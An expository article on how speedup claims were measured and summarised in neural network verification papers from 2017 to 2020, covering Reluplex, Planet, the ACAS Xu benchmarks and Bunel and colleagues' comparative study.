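# Speedup claims in neural network verification papers, 2017 to 2020, and how they held up

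## Verification queries and how solver speed is measured

A neural network verifier is a program that tries to prove that a network's outputs satisfy a stated condition for every input in a given region. *Reluplex* (Katz, Barrett and colleagues, 2017) presented a verifier that could handle networks about ten times larger than earlier programs could. Over the next three years, other groups published competing verifiers, and most reported speedups of tens to thousands of times over Reluplex or one another.

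Speedup here means the baseline's time divided by the new tool's time. The number is hard to misread for one query that both programs finish on the same machine. But authors usually run dozens or hundreds of queries, some of which one program never finishes, and then summarize the results in a single figure. The way they summarize the results can change that figure by a factor of a hundred.

### What a verifier has to decide

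A query consists of a network $f$, a bounded region $\mathcal{X}$ of inputs, and a set $\mathcal{Y}$ of acceptable outputs. In the notation of Liu, Strong and colleagues (2020), in *Algorithms for Verifying Deep Neural Networks*, the verifier must establish that

$$x \in \mathcal{X} \Rightarrow f(x) \in \mathcal{Y}.$$

Many verifiers search the region for an input whose output breaks the condition. The answer SAT means that such a counterexample exists, so the property is false. UNSAT means that none exists, which proves the property. The names come from logic, where a formula is satisfiable if some assignment makes it true, and here the formula describes a violation. A timeout means that the program reached the experimenter's time limit without an answer, which shows only that the query needs more time than that.

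The difficulty comes from the ReLU, the function max(0, x) that these networks apply at each hidden unit. Each unit first computes a weighted sum of the values in the layer before it. If that sum is positive everywhere in the region, the ReLU passes it on unchanged, and if it is negative everywhere, the ReLU outputs zero, so the unit is linear in both cases. If every unit is linear, the query becomes a system of linear inequalities, which standard solvers handle quickly. If the sum can take either sign, the ReLU is undecided and the verifier has to consider both possibilities. This case split turns one problem into two. With $n$ undecided ReLUs there can be $2^n$ problems, or about $2 \times 10^{90}$ for $n = 300$.

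Katz and colleagues proved the problem NP-complete, and no known method avoids this worst case. Real queries are often easier because fixing one ReLU narrows the ranges of others. Katz and colleagues found that after Reluplex had split on about 10% of the ReLUs, the rest were often settled without further splits. Thirty splits still allow about a billion combinations, but a verifier can rule out many of them without checking them individually.

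For example, suppose a toy network has one input x between −1 and 1, two hidden units that compute max(0, x) and max(0, −x), and an output that adds them. The output is |x|, so it never exceeds 1. The query is whether the output always stays below 1.5. Bound propagation, which passes ranges through the network layer by layer, gives each hidden unit the range 0 to 1 and the output the range 0 to 2. That range is correct but too wide to prove the property, because it ignores that the two units are never positive together. Splitting on the sign of x settles both ReLUs at once. The output is then x for x ≥ 0 and −x for x ≤ 0, so its upper bound is 1 in both halves and the property holds.

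An incomplete verifier can prove some true properties but not all of them. For example, a verifier that stops after computing initial bounds must answer "unknown" if those bounds don't prove or disprove the property, and giving it more time would not help. A complete verifier would settle every query if it had unlimited time and exact arithmetic. Many complete verifiers use branch and bound, which splits the problem into parts and computes a bound for each one. If the bound proves the property for a part, the verifier discards that part. Otherwise, it splits the part again, which it can do by fixing the phase of a ReLU or halving the range of an input.

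Neither condition in that definition holds in practice. Time limits cut the search short, and Katz and colleagues used floating-point arithmetic because exact computation is usually at least ten times slower. They added checks on the accumulated rounding error but said that these checks do not guarantee a correct answer.

An incomplete verifier can easily finish a thousand times sooner than a complete one but return "unknown" on exactly the queries that made the complete one slow. The time it took to return "unknown" is not a solve time, and a speedup ratio that treats it as one compares failing to answer a query with answering it.

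### ACAS Xu and image classifiers

Many of the comparisons from 2017 to 2020 use the same small networks, built for ACAS Xu, a collision-avoidance system for unmanned aircraft. Its developers had been storing its decisions in a lookup table of more than 2 GB. That size was a concern for certified avionics hardware, so they explored neural networks as a compact replacement. Katz and colleagues used a prototype with 45 networks, one for each combination of the previous advisory and a discrete value of the time until the aircraft lose vertical separation. Each network has 5 inputs (the distance to the intruder, two angles and two speeds), 6 hidden layers of 50 ReLUs, and 5 outputs. The outputs are scores for "clear of conflict" and for weak and strong turns to the left and right, and the network advises the option with the lowest score. Katz and colleagues checked ten properties, including that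 a network never advises "clear of conflict" in certain situations where the intruder is directly ahead.

The other common kind of query concerns local robustness. Take an image $x_0$ that the network classifies correctly, and let every pixel change by at most some small amount $\epsilon$. The region is then

$$\mathcal{X} = \{x : \|x - x_0\|_\infty \le \epsilon\},$$

and the condition is that the score of the correct label stays above the score of every other label. A test set of 100 images yields 100 queries. An image from MNIST, a standard collection of handwritten digits, has 28 × 28 pixels and so gives the network 784 inputs instead of 5. Halving every input range once cuts an ACAS Xu region into 32 boxes. The same operation on an MNIST image would produce $2^{784}$. A verifier that gets its speed from splitting inputs may do very well on ACAS Xu and have no advantage at all on images,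 so a speedup on one family is weak evidence about the other.

Even within one family of queries, the choice of query can affect solving time more than any other factor. Katz and colleagues ran local robustness queries on a single ACAS Xu network, shrinking the region around each point in steps. For one point, Reluplex took 14,560 seconds to prove robustness at a radius of 0.1 and 6 seconds at 0.01. The times differ by a factor of about 2,400, although the network, the program and the answer were the same.

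### Reducing many queries to one number

Write $b_i$ for the baseline's time on query $i$ and $t_i$ for the new tool's time, so that the speedup on that query is $s_i = b_i / t_i$. The usual summaries over $n$ queries are these:

- the ratio of total times, $\sum b_i / \sum t_i$
- the arithmetic mean of the per-query ratios, $\frac{1}{n}\sum s_i$
- their geometric mean, $(s_1 s_2 \cdots s_n)^{1/n}$
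- their median, the middle value once the ratios are in order (with an even number of queries, the average of the middle two)

In a hypothetical case with four queries and a time limit of one hour, the baseline fails to finish query D, and the experimenter records its time as the limit, 3,600 seconds.

| Query | Baseline (s) | New tool (s) | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 2 | 4 | 0.5 |
| B | 8 | 4 | 2 |
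| C | 40 | 10 | 4 |
| D | 3,600 (timeout) | 3.6 | 1,000 |

An author could report a speedup of 3, 8, 169 or 252 from these eight times. The next table gives each summary for the one-hour limit, for a ten-minute limit, and for the three queries that both programs solved.

| Summary | Limit 3,600 s | Limit 600 s | Without query D |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ratio of totals | 169 | 30 | 2.8 |
| Arithmetic mean | 252 | 43 | 2.2 |
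| Geometric mean | 8.0 | 5.1 | 1.6 |
| Median | 3 | 3 | 2 |

The ratio of totals depends mostly on the queries that take longest. That is reasonable for estimating how long the whole batch will take, but here query D accounts for nearly 99% of the baseline's total, and the other three queries add very little.

The arithmetic mean of ratios is harder to defend because one extreme ratio can dominate it and because it depends on which program's time is the numerator. Averaging the four ratios gave a speedup of 252, but averaging their inverses gives the new tool 0.69 of the baseline's time, a speedup of about 1.5. The geometric mean avoids this inconsistency because swapping the programs simply inverts it. However, *Assessing the Effectiveness of (Parallel) Branch-and-bound Algorithms* (2021) notes that a few instances can dominate it too, particularly ones with very small values. The median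 resists outliers best, but it ignores how large the largest gains are, and those gains may be the reason for building a new verifier.

Programs can also be compared by success rate instead of a ratio of times. The success rate is the share of queries that a program solves within the time limit. In the example, it is 75% for the baseline and 100% for the new tool. This measure also depends on the limit. With a limit of five seconds, the new tool solves three queries and the baseline solves one. With a limit of three seconds, the baseline still solves one and the new tool solves none.

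A cactus plot has a curve for each program showing how many queries it solves within each time limit. *Reliable benchmarking* (Beyer, Löwe and Wendler, 2017) builds the curve by sorting the program's successful times from fastest to slowest and plotting the n-th fastest time against n. Some papers, including *The SAT Museum* (Biere, Fleury and colleagues, 2023), swap the axes, putting time on the horizontal axis so that a higher curve means more solved instances. In *SMT-Solving Induction Proofs of Inequalities* (2023), the vertical axis is the running total of the sorted times, so two plots that look alike can measure different things.

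The plot sorts each program's results separately, so it does not show which query produced each result. Beyer and colleagues point out that two programs can have identical curves without producing a similar result on any input. The horizontal or vertical gap between two curves therefore does not measure the speedup on any particular query.

### What a timeout does to a ratio

The 3,600 seconds for query D in the example is only a lower bound on the baseline's time, since the baseline might have needed another minute or a year. The ratio of 1,000 is therefore also a lower bound, and it understates the new tool's speedup. The recorded speedup also depends on the time limit the experimenter chose. Cutting the limit from an hour to ten minutes reduces the ratio of totals from 169 to 30, although neither program has changed.

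When only the new tool times out, the recorded ratio overstates its speedup. If a fifth query is added that the baseline solves in 1,800 seconds and the new tool does not solve within the hour, the recorded ratio for that query is 0.5, but the true one could be far smaller. The ratio of totals falls from 169 to 1.5, and even 1.5 is too high. If both programs time out, the recorded ratio is exactly 1 because of the limit, whatever their true solving times.

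Researchers in neighbouring fields still count an unsolved run as taking the full time limit, as in the evaluation of a linear-programming solver in *H-PDLP* (2026). The alternative is to average only over solved instances and report the number of failures separately. *Assessing the Effectiveness of (Parallel) Branch-and-bound Algorithms* warns that this is biased towards programs that are very good on some instances and fail completely on others.

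Katz and colleagues' own results show how much the two conventions can differ. They gave Reluplex and Gurobi, a commercial optimiser, eight simple queries with a limit of four hours each. Gurobi solved three of them in about one second each, while Reluplex took 17 seconds in total for the same three. Gurobi timed out on the other five, which Reluplex solved in a total of 120 seconds. Gurobi is almost six times faster if the timeouts are left out, but Reluplex is about 526 times faster if each timeout is counted as 14,400 seconds. Katz and colleagues computed neither ratio and printed dashes for the unsolved queries. Their table is best read as a count of queries solved, which was eight for Reluplex and three for Gurobi.

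### Wall-clock time, core time and the machine

Wall-clock time is the time between starting a program and getting its answer. Core time is wall-clock time multiplied by the number of processor cores in use. The two measures give the same speedup when both programs run on one core, but they can give very different speedups when one of the programs runs in parallel.

Suppose a baseline takes 160 seconds on one core and a new tool takes 10 seconds on 32 cores. The new tool is 16 times faster by wall-clock time, but it uses 320 core-seconds, so it is half as fast by core time. The wall-clock speedup matters to someone waiting for one urgent answer. With hundreds of queries, a user could run 32 copies of the baseline in parallel and, if they did not slow each other down, finish a query every 5 seconds on average, compared with every 10 seconds for the new tool. Parallelism also affects time limits,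 since a one-hour wall-clock limit on 32 cores allows 32 core-hours of search.

Beyer and colleagues consider wall-clock time alone insufficient for comparing multithreaded tools. They recommend measuring CPU time, the processor time used by a program and all its child processes. CPU time can be lower than core time because cores may sit idle. Their method excludes graphics processors, which core counts cannot account for. The organisers of the annual verification competition match machines by price instead. According to Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues (2026), in *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)*, entrants could choose either a machine with 64 virtual processors and no graphics processor or one with fewer processors and one graphics card.

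On easy queries, start-up time can decide the result. Ladner and colleagues measured it by running every entrant on trivial networks, and the tools' minimum times ranged from 0.9 to 10.9 seconds. If the fastest and slowest tools each needed 0.1 seconds for the proof itself, the recorded speedup would be 11-fold, nearly all of it from loading software.

All of this assumes that both times in the ratio come from the same computer. To meet that requirement, Biere and colleagues ported three decades of solvers for propositional logic to modern compilers so that they could run them all on identical processors with the same time limit. Some verification papers instead used copied times, meaning baseline figures from an earlier paper's table, and divided them by new times measured on a different computer. The resulting ratio includes the difference between the two computers, which a reader cannot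 separate from the difference between the two programs without a rerun.

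## Reluplex and Planet set the first baselines (2017)

Many of the baseline times in later papers came from Reluplex, published in February 2017, and Planet, published that May by Rüdiger Ehlers of the University of Bremen. Both are complete verifiers that use the free linear-programming library GLPK. Reluplex puts off choosing a phase for each ReLU as long as it can, while Planet starts trying phases almost at once.

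### How Reluplex searches

Reluplex extends the simplex method, a standard algorithm for solving systems of linear equations and inequalities. Simplex gives the variables values that always satisfy the equations but may lie outside their allowed bounds. At each step, it moves one out-of-bounds value back within its bounds and adjusts others to keep the equations true, which may push another variable out. It stops when every variable is within bounds, which gives a solution, or when a variable is out of bounds and no other variable can move to bring it closer to its bounds, which proves that no solution exists.

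A ReLU doesn't fit into this scheme because max(0, x) is not linear. Katz and colleagues therefore gave each ReLU two variables, one for its input (the weighted sum) and one for its output, and allowed the two to disagree for a while. The program then runs a loop:

1. Repair any variable that is out of bounds, as ordinary simplex does.
2. Once all bounds hold, look for a ReLU whose output differs from max(0, input). If there is none, answer SAT.
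3. Otherwise, change the input or the output of one such ReLU so that they agree, and return to step 1, since the change may have broken a bound elsewhere.
4. If the same ReLU has already needed five repairs, split on it. One branch requires its input to be at least 0 and the other requires it to be at most 0.

The answer is UNSAT when simplex has failed in every branch. Katz and colleagues chose the threshold of five by experiment. Without a fixed threshold, the program could repair the same few ReLUs forever.

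The Reluplex paper's worked example uses the two-unit network from the previous section, whose output is |x|. The query asks whether some input between 0 and 1 gives an output between 0.5 and 1. Every variable starts at 0, so the output is too low and Reluplex raises it to 0.5. The output is the sum of the two hidden units, so the first unit's output has to rise to 0.5 as well. All bounds now hold, but the first unit's output no longer matches its input, which is still 0. Reluplex raises that input to 0.5, and the equations then force x to 0.5 and the second unit's input to −0.5. Both ReLUs are now correct, since max(0, 0.5) = 0.5 and max(0, −0.5) = 0, so Reluplex returns SAT without any splits.

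An UNSAT answer takes more work, because the program has to rule out every branch it opens. Reluplex limits the number of branches in two ways. It repeatedly derives tighter bounds from the equations, and if the bounds show that a ReLU's input can only be positive or only negative, it fixes the phase without splitting. It also traces contradictions back to their cause. If eight nested splits end in a contradiction that the fifth one produced, Reluplex undoes the sixth, seventh and eighth together instead of trying their alternatives one by one.

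### How Planet searches

Ehlers (2017), in *Formal Verification of Piece-Wise Linear Feed-Forward Neural Networks*, began with a linear approximation of the whole network. Suppose a ReLU has input $c$ and output $d$, and bound propagation has shown that $c$ lies between $l < 0$ and $u > 0$. Planet replaces the ReLU with three linear constraints:

$$d \ge 0, \qquad d \ge c, \qquad d \le \frac{u\,(c - l)}{u - l}.$$

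On a plot of $d$ against $c$, these enclose a triangle with corners at $(l, 0)$, $(0, 0)$ and $(u, u)$. The true ReLU follows the two lower edges, so the triangle contains every correct pair of values and some incorrect ones.

This relaxation can be much tighter than plain ranges. Bound propagation alone could not prove that the output of the |x| network stays below 1.5 for x between −1 and 1. The triangles limit the first hidden unit to at most (x + 1)/2 and the second to at most (1 − x)/2. These limits add up to 1, so the property follows without any splits.

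Planet also uses the relaxation to tighten its bounds. It finds the smallest and largest value each unit can take under the linear constraints, including those of the property, and builds narrower triangles from the results. It repeats this until the bounds barely change.

A SAT solver then leads the search. It looks for true-or-false assignments that satisfy a logical formula, whose variables here stand for the phases of the ReLUs. Before each new guess, a linear-programming solver checks whether the phases chosen so far are compatible with the relaxation. If they aren't, Planet looks for a small group of phases that already conflict and forbids that combination for the rest of the search. After each guess, it also passes bounds through the network, which often settles more phases with little computation. Once every phase is fixed, the relaxation is exact, and any remaining solution is a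 counterexample.

According to *Branch and Bound for Piecewise Linear Neural Network Verification* (2019), Planet's relaxation is tighter than Reluplex's, but Planet has no heuristic for choosing which ReLUs to split on first. The SAT solver makes that choice using general-purpose rules that don't take the network into account.

### Comparisons with general-purpose solvers

Katz and colleagues had few specialised verifiers to test against, since earlier ones could handle only about 20 hidden units. Their eight-query comparison with Gurobi, described in the previous section, also included four SMT solvers (general-purpose programs for logical formulas that contain arithmetic) under the same four-hour limit. The queries used two arbitrarily chosen ACAS Xu networks, and each tested whether a particular output score could reach a given constant.

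| Solver | Queries solved (of 8) | Time per solved query (s) |
|---|---|---|
| Reluplex | 8 | 2 to 93 |
| Gurobi | 3 | 1 each |
| Yices | 2 | 1 and 37 |
| MathSat | 2 | 2,040 and 9,780 |
| CVC4 | 0 | – |
| Z3 | 0 | – |

All eight queries were satisfiable, so a program could stop as soon as it found one suitable input, which Reluplex's repair loop is designed to do without splitting. The results are therefore weak evidence of how the six programs would compare at proving a property, which is the main purpose of a verifier. Katz and colleagues attributed the SMT solvers' poor results to their lack of direct support for ReLUs and their use of exact arithmetic. Part of Reluplex's lead over them therefore came from accepting rounding errors that those solvers avoid.

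Gurobi's result depends heavily on how it received the problem. In their appendix, Katz and colleagues describe a MILP encoding with two 0-or-1 variables per ReLU, $b_{\text{on}}$ and $b_{\text{off}}$, and a "very large" constant $M$. For a ReLU with input $x$ and output $y$, the constraints amount to

$$b_{\text{on}} + b_{\text{off}} = 1, \qquad y \ge 0, \qquad x - M b_{\text{off}} \le y \le x + M b_{\text{off}}, \qquad y \le M b_{\text{on}}, \qquad x \le M b_{\text{on}}.$$

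If $b_{\text{on}} = 1$, these force $y = x$. If $b_{\text{off}} = 1$, they force $y = 0$ and $x \le 0$. The encoding is correct, but MILP solvers first allow fractional values for the 0-or-1 variables and use the resulting bounds to discard parts of the search. With both variables at one half and $x = 0$, the constraints allow $y$ to be as large as $M/2$. If $M$ is a million, a ReLU that should output 0 may output 500,000, and the solver can discard almost none of the search with a bound that loose. If the true range of $x$ were −1 to 1, setting $M = 1$ would be enough, and the same calculation would limit $y$ to one half, as Planet's triangle does.

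Gurobi's logs fit this explanation. Katz and colleagues report that Gurobi was quick whenever it could answer without splitting and timed out whenever it had to split. Their table shows that Reluplex beat Gurobi using this encoding, but it doesn't show that Reluplex beat MILP solving in general.

Ehlers ran a related experiment on a different network, which predicts from six inputs whether two vehicles on curved paths will collide. The network has 40 linear units, a layer of max-pooling units (each of which outputs the largest of its inputs), 19 ReLUs and 2 output units. Ehlers did not test Reluplex because it did not support max-pooling. He instead compared Planet with Yices and Gurobi, which he picked because they had done best in Katz and colleagues' test.

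The queries measured how far each of 100 inputs could move before the network's answer might change. Ehlers searched for that distance by binary search, using five queries per input, or 500 in total. All the programs ran on one thread of the same laptop processor, a 1.6 GHz Intel Core i5, with a limit of one hour per query. Ehlers ran Yices and Gurobi both on the plain problem and with Planet's linear constraints added, and included the time needed to compute those constraints in the results.

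Both solvers were too slow to be practical on the plain problem. With the added constraints, Yices was still slower than Planet, but Gurobi was a little faster than Planet on most queries. Ehlers attributed this to Gurobi being a highly optimised commercial product, whereas Planet spent most of its time in the slower GLPK. The paper reports the results in a cactus plot without a table of times, so an exact speedup can't be calculated. The results do show that the relaxation mattered more than the specialised search around it. Planet was not the fastest known method even in the paper that introduced it, so a later speedup over Planet is not necessarily a speedup over the best method of 2017.

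Ehlers also tried Planet on an MNIST classifier with one convolutional layer, and the times varied widely between queries. Planet took about 4 minutes to find an image that the network scored as a "2" by a margin of 20, and 33 minutes for a margin of 30. At a margin of 35, both Planet and Gurobi with the added constraints timed out after four hours, but Planet needed less than 5 minutes to prove that no image reaches a margin of 50. Planet also proved in under 2 minutes that adding noise of up to 8% per pixel to a picture of a "3" could not make the network label it a "4", but it timed out at 12%. These are single queries on one network, too few to serve as a benchmark.

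### The ten ACAS Xu properties

Later papers mostly took their Reluplex baseline from a second experiment, in which Katz and colleagues checked ten properties of the ACAS Xu networks. Each time below is the total for all the networks in that row. COC stands for the advisory "clear of conflict".

| Property | Condition | Networks and result | Total time (s) | Case splits |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Distant, much slower intruder: COC score at most 1,500 | 41 UNSAT, 4 timeouts | 394,517 | 1,522,384 |
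| 2 | Same situation: COC never has the worst score | 1 UNSAT | 463 | 88,388 |
| | | 35 SAT | 82,419 | 284,515 |
| 3 | Intruder ahead and approaching: never COC | 42 UNSAT | 28,156 | 52,080 |
| 4 | Intruder ahead, moving away more slowly: never COC | 42 UNSAT | 12,475 | 23,940 |
| 5 | Intruder near, approaching from the left: strong right | 1 UNSAT | 19,355 | 58,914 |
| 6 | Intruder sufficiently far away: COC | 1 UNSAT | 180,288 | 548,496 |
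| 7 | Large vertical separation: never a strong turn | 1 timeout | – | – |
| 8 | Large vertical separation after weak left: COC or weak left | 1 SAT | 40,102 | 116,697 |
| 9 | Nearby intruder after weak right: strong left | 1 UNSAT | 99,634 | 227,002 |
| 10 | Far-away intruder: COC | 1 UNSAT | 19,944 | 88,520 |

Reluplex settled 166 of 171 queries, where each query pairs one property with one network. The reported times add up to 877,353 seconds, or just over ten days. The 35 violations of property 2 turned out to be acceptable behaviour, because the networks are strongly biased towards repeating their previous advisory. The counterexample to property 8 confirmed a discrepancy with the original lookup table that simulations had already revealed.

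Katz and colleagues did not state what computer they used or how long they let each query run. The four-hour limit from the first experiment cannot have applied, since property 6 took 50 hours on a single network. Those 50 hours may cover several searches, because property 6 is violated if any of four other advisories scores better than COC, and its input region has two separate pieces, which makes eight combinations. But even eight searches would have averaged more than six hours each. *Formal Security Analysis of Neural Networks using Symbolic Intervals* (2018), which introduced the verifier ReluVal, notes that Reluplex had different time limits for different properties and lists property 7 as taking more than 86,400 seconds, or one day.

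The same ReluVal paper reports Reluplex times that are between 12% and 24% higher than the 2017 ones for the six properties that Reluplex proved on every network it tried (3, 4, 5, 6, 9 and 10). A slower computer could explain the difference, but nobody can check that without knowing the original machine. The difference is trivial for a claimed thousandfold speedup, though it would matter for a claimed speedup of 1.5 times.

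The 2017 table also leaves out the times for individual networks, so a reader cannot compute a median or a geometric mean over the 166 solved queries. It doesn't give the time spent on the five timeouts either. For the one network that satisfied property 2, Reluplex took about 0.005 seconds per case split, compared with 0.2 to 0.6 seconds in every other row. At the usual pace, that network's 88,388 splits would have taken at least 20,000 seconds instead of 463. The network may have been unusually easy to search, or the number may be a misprint.

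### Why later papers used these times

The main reason was probably convenience. Katz and colleagues put their program and experiments online, and Ehlers released Planet as open-source software with the scripts for training and testing the networks, so anyone with a new verifier could run it on the same queries and rerun the older programs. The Oxford group behind the first common test, in November 2017, reused Ehlers's 500 queries as its CollisionDetection suite. Its code repository, oval-group's *PLNN verification*, supports running both Reluplex and Planet.

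The ACAS Xu networks also came from a real application and were small enough that a new program had a chance of finishing. ReluVal's developers used all ten properties, and so did those of its successor, Neurify, in *Efficient Formal Safety Analysis of Neural Networks* (2018). Verivital's *ACAS Xu Collision Avoidance*, a tutorial for the verifier NNV, still presents the networks as the field's canonical benchmark. Scopus, a citation database, lists 1,327 citations of the Reluplex paper by Katz and colleagues, and researchers continue to build on the algorithm, as in *Conv-Reluplex* (2026), a framework for convolutional networks.

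Reluplex's long running times also made very large speedups possible. A verifier that took one minute per network would be about 3,000 times faster than Reluplex on property 6, but only 5 times faster on property 4, where Reluplex averaged 297 seconds per network. The largest speedup in a table will therefore tend to come from one of the slow properties that Katz and colleagues tried on a single network.

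Properties 5, 6, 8, 9 and 10 accounted for only 5 of the 166 solved queries, or 3%, but 41% of the running time. Properties 3 and 4 accounted for 84 queries, about half, but less than 5% of the time. A new verifier could therefore be slower than Reluplex on all 84 and still cut the ten-day total substantially.

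## The first common test by Bunel and colleagues (November 2017)

By autumn 2017, readers could not tell whether Reluplex or Planet was faster. Katz and colleagues had run Reluplex on ACAS Xu, and Ehlers had run Planet on a vehicle-collision network and a digit classifier, but neither had run the other's program. On 1 November 2017, Rudy Bunel, Ilker Turkaslan and colleagues, a group based mainly at Oxford, posted the first test of both programs, *Piecewise Linear Neural Networks Verification: A comparative study*. They also tested two verifiers of their own, one using MILP and a new one using branch and bound. They later changed the paper's title, method and benchmarks, but the results below are from the first version.

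### One core and two hours for every tool

Each run had one core of an Intel i7-5930K desktop processor, 20 GB of memory and a two-hour time limit. With only one core, parallelism could not distort the speedups. The group measured all the running times itself instead of copying any from earlier papers.

The two-hour limit was strict compared with the running times in the original Reluplex experiments. Katz and colleagues had reported between 5 and 50 hours for each of properties 5, 6, 8, 9 and 10, and an average of 2.7 hours per network for the 41 networks on which Reluplex proved property 1. On a similar computer, Reluplex would now time out on many of these problems. The limit also caps the measured speedups. Reluplex had taken 180,288 seconds on property 6, but a run stopped at 7,200 seconds counts as only a twenty-fifth of that.

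The four programs did not all read the same file formats, so the code that oval-group released with the study converts the ACAS Xu files for Planet and the group's own tools, and the vehicle-collision files for Reluplex. The release also includes a slightly extended copy of Reluplex and scripts that rerun every tool on every suite.

Some queries needed more than a change of format, since Reluplex had no support for max-pooling units. In *Branch and Bound for Piecewise Linear Neural Network Verification*, the later journal version of the study, Bunel and colleagues explain how they rewrote these units as ReLUs. For two values $a$ and $b$, where $b$ is never below some known number $l$, they used

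$$\max(a, b) = \max(a - b,\, 0) + \max(b - l,\, 0) + l.$$

The second ReLU is always positive, so it never needs a case split. A unit that takes the largest of four values needs three such comparisons, which can add as many as three undecided ReLUs. Planet handles such a unit directly by trying each of the four values as the largest.

The group's branch-and-bound verifier first adds layers to the network so that it has a single output, which is positive when the property holds. It then looks for the lowest value that this output can take:

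1. Pick the part of the input region whose lower bound is currently the smallest.
2. Cut it in half across its longest side.
3. For each half, compute new ranges for the hidden units with a linear-programming solver, and build Planet's triangles from them.
4. Minimise the output under those constraints, which gives a lower bound for that half. If the bound is above zero, discard the half.
5. Run the network on random points in the half. If one gives a negative output, it is a counterexample, and the answer is SAT.

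The verifier returns UNSAT once no parts are left. It splits the inputs and rebuilds the triangles after every split, whereas Planet builds its triangles once, before the search, and then splits on ReLU phases. Rebuilding makes the triangles tighter because smaller boxes give narrower ranges.

### The three suites

The study used 769 properties in three suites: 188 for ACAS Xu, 500 in CollisionDetection and 81 in TwinStream.

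The ACAS suite uses the networks and specifications that Katz and colleagues released. It has 188 properties, while their own table has 171 property-network pairs, so success rates on the two sets are not directly comparable.

CollisionDetection consists of the 500 vehicle-collision queries from the Planet paper. For each input, Ehlers had run a binary search over the range 0 to 0.05, stopping once the answer was precise to 0.002. The fifth query for an input therefore typically lies within about 0.0016 of the point where the property stops being true. These queries are a demanding test of numerical accuracy because a small rounding error can flip the answer, but the network is too small to test speed well, with only six inputs and a few dozen hidden units.

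Bunel and colleagues built TwinStream themselves. Each network contains two identical halves, called streams, which receive the same input. The last layer subtracts one stream's output from the other's and adds a positive constant $m$, the margin. No connection runs between the streams before that layer. If each stream computes $s(x)$ for an input $x$, the output of the whole network is

$$f(x) = s(x) - s(x) + m = m.$$ The query asks whether the output is always positive, which is true by construction. Any SAT answer on this suite is therefore a mistake, and the group's comparison script has a special setting for it.

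The 81 networks cover every combination of three input sizes (5, 10 or 25), three depths (2, 4 or 5 layers), three widths (5, 10 or 25 units per layer in each stream) and three margins. None has more than 250 ReLUs, compared with 300 in an ACAS Xu network. Their weights are random, and Bunel and colleagues warn in the journal version that the networks may not represent real uses. Two copies of one network do occur in practice, for example when a verifier must prove that nearby inputs always produce similar outputs, but those copies receive different inputs and do not cancel exactly.

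### Results on each suite

On ACAS, the new verifier solved seven more properties than Reluplex, and both solved far more than the other two programs. The counts below are calculated from the published percentages.

| Verifier | ACAS properties solved (of 188) | Success rate |
|---|---|---|
| Branch and bound | 157 | 83.51% |
| Reluplex | 150 | 79.79% |
| MILP | 93 | 49.47% |
| Planet | 87 | 46.28% |

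Reluplex had settled 97% of the queries in the original experiments. The two-hour limit probably explains much of the drop to 80%, although the different set of properties may also have contributed.

Branch and bound solved seven more properties than Reluplex, a small lead, and it may have missed some that Reluplex solved. All four programs failed on 26 properties, and each of the other 162 was solved by at least one. Of those 162, Reluplex missed 12 and branch and bound missed 5. Branch and bound therefore solved between 7 and 12 properties that Reluplex did not, and Reluplex solved at most 5 that branch and bound did not.

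The programs differed little in speed on CollisionDetection, with average times ranging from seconds to about half a minute. Planet was usually the fastest, whereas in Ehlers's test, Gurobi with Planet's constraints had been slightly faster. The order may have changed because the Oxford group's MILP program was written in Python, where loading software and building the model can take up much of such a short run. Comparing the programs' answers was more informative than comparing their times, because it exposed errors in published programs.

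The ranking of the MILP program and branch and bound depended on the benchmark. On TwinStream, the MILP program came first with 53 of the 81 properties (65.43%), and branch and bound came last with 23 (28.40%). On ACAS, branch and bound had been the best of the four methods and MILP one of the two worst.

### Why the ranking reversed

The results depend partly on what each program splits. Splitting the input region works well when there are few inputs, because a handful of cuts makes every part small. If few ReLUs are undecided, splitting on their phases works well. An ACAS Xu network has 5 inputs and 300 ReLUs, which favours splitting the input region. Some TwinStream networks have 25 inputs, and halving each one once produces about 34 million boxes. Other TwinStream networks have only a few ReLUs per layer, so a phase-splitting program has few cases to check.

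The identical streams also make phase splits unusually effective. The smallest possible version has one input x between −1 and 2, one ReLU computing max(0, x) in each stream, and a margin of 0.1, so its true output is always 0.1. Planet's triangles do not force the two ReLUs to be equal. At x = 0, the first can output 0 while the second outputs 2/3, so the lower bound on the network's output is 0.1 − 2/3, or about −0.57, and the proof fails.

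Splitting on the phase of the first ReLU settles the query immediately. The second ReLU has the same input, so the split fixes its phase too, and the two outputs cancel exactly in both branches (x ≥ 0 and x ≤ 0).

Repeatedly halving the input range takes longer because the cuts never land on zero. The first three are at 0.5, −0.25 and 0.125. After each cut, one piece still contains zero and its ReLUs are still undecided, but the error there halves, from 2/3 to 1/3, then 1/6, then 1/12. It therefore takes three cuts to bring the error below the margin of 0.1. With a margin of 0.001, the verifier would need ten cuts, while a phase-splitting program would still need one split. With more inputs, a ReLU switches phase along a surface instead of at a single point, and the verifier has to keep cutting every box that the surface passes through.

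But the number of inputs cannot be the whole explanation. Of the 81 TwinStream networks, 27 have five inputs, like the ACAS Xu networks. Branch and bound solved only 23 of the 81, so it failed on at least four of those 27, even though none of them has more ReLUs than an ACAS Xu network.

Later experiments by the same group suggest two other causes. When Bunel and colleagues reran TwinStream for the journal version, MILP again came first and the input-splitting methods last. They concluded that phase splitting is better when units in the same layer are highly correlated, even in small networks. But a version of their own verifier that split on phases also did poorly, which they attributed mainly to the time spent recomputing its bounds for every part.

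On a sample of 20 ACAS properties, the input-splitting verifier took an average of 2.11 seconds for each part of the search, compared with 0.30 for Reluplex, 0.017 for MILP and 0.0015 for Planet. At those rates, it could process about 3,400 parts in two hours, while MILP could process 420,000 and Planet 4.8 million. Spending two seconds on a part is worthwhile if the tighter bounds let the verifier discard large regions, but on TwinStream it often can't discard a region until that region is very small. Gurobi may have had a further advantage on TwinStream, which contains duplicated equations by design, because MILP solvers usually remove duplicates before they start searching.

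The same experiments suggest that Bunel and colleagues' 2017 lead over Planet on ACAS came more from better bounds than from the choice of what to split. They compared two versions of their verifier, one that cut the longest input range and one that split on phases, and found only a small difference. The phase-splitting version used the same splits and the same relaxation as Planet but did much better, which they credited to rebuilding the triangles after each split.

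### The ACAS speedup over Reluplex

In Bunel and colleagues' ACAS tests, Reluplex's average time was about 16 times that of branch and bound on the SAT properties and about 2.5 times on the UNSAT ones. These averages count a timeout as 7,200 seconds and leave out the 26 properties that no program solved, which have no known answer and so could not go into either group.

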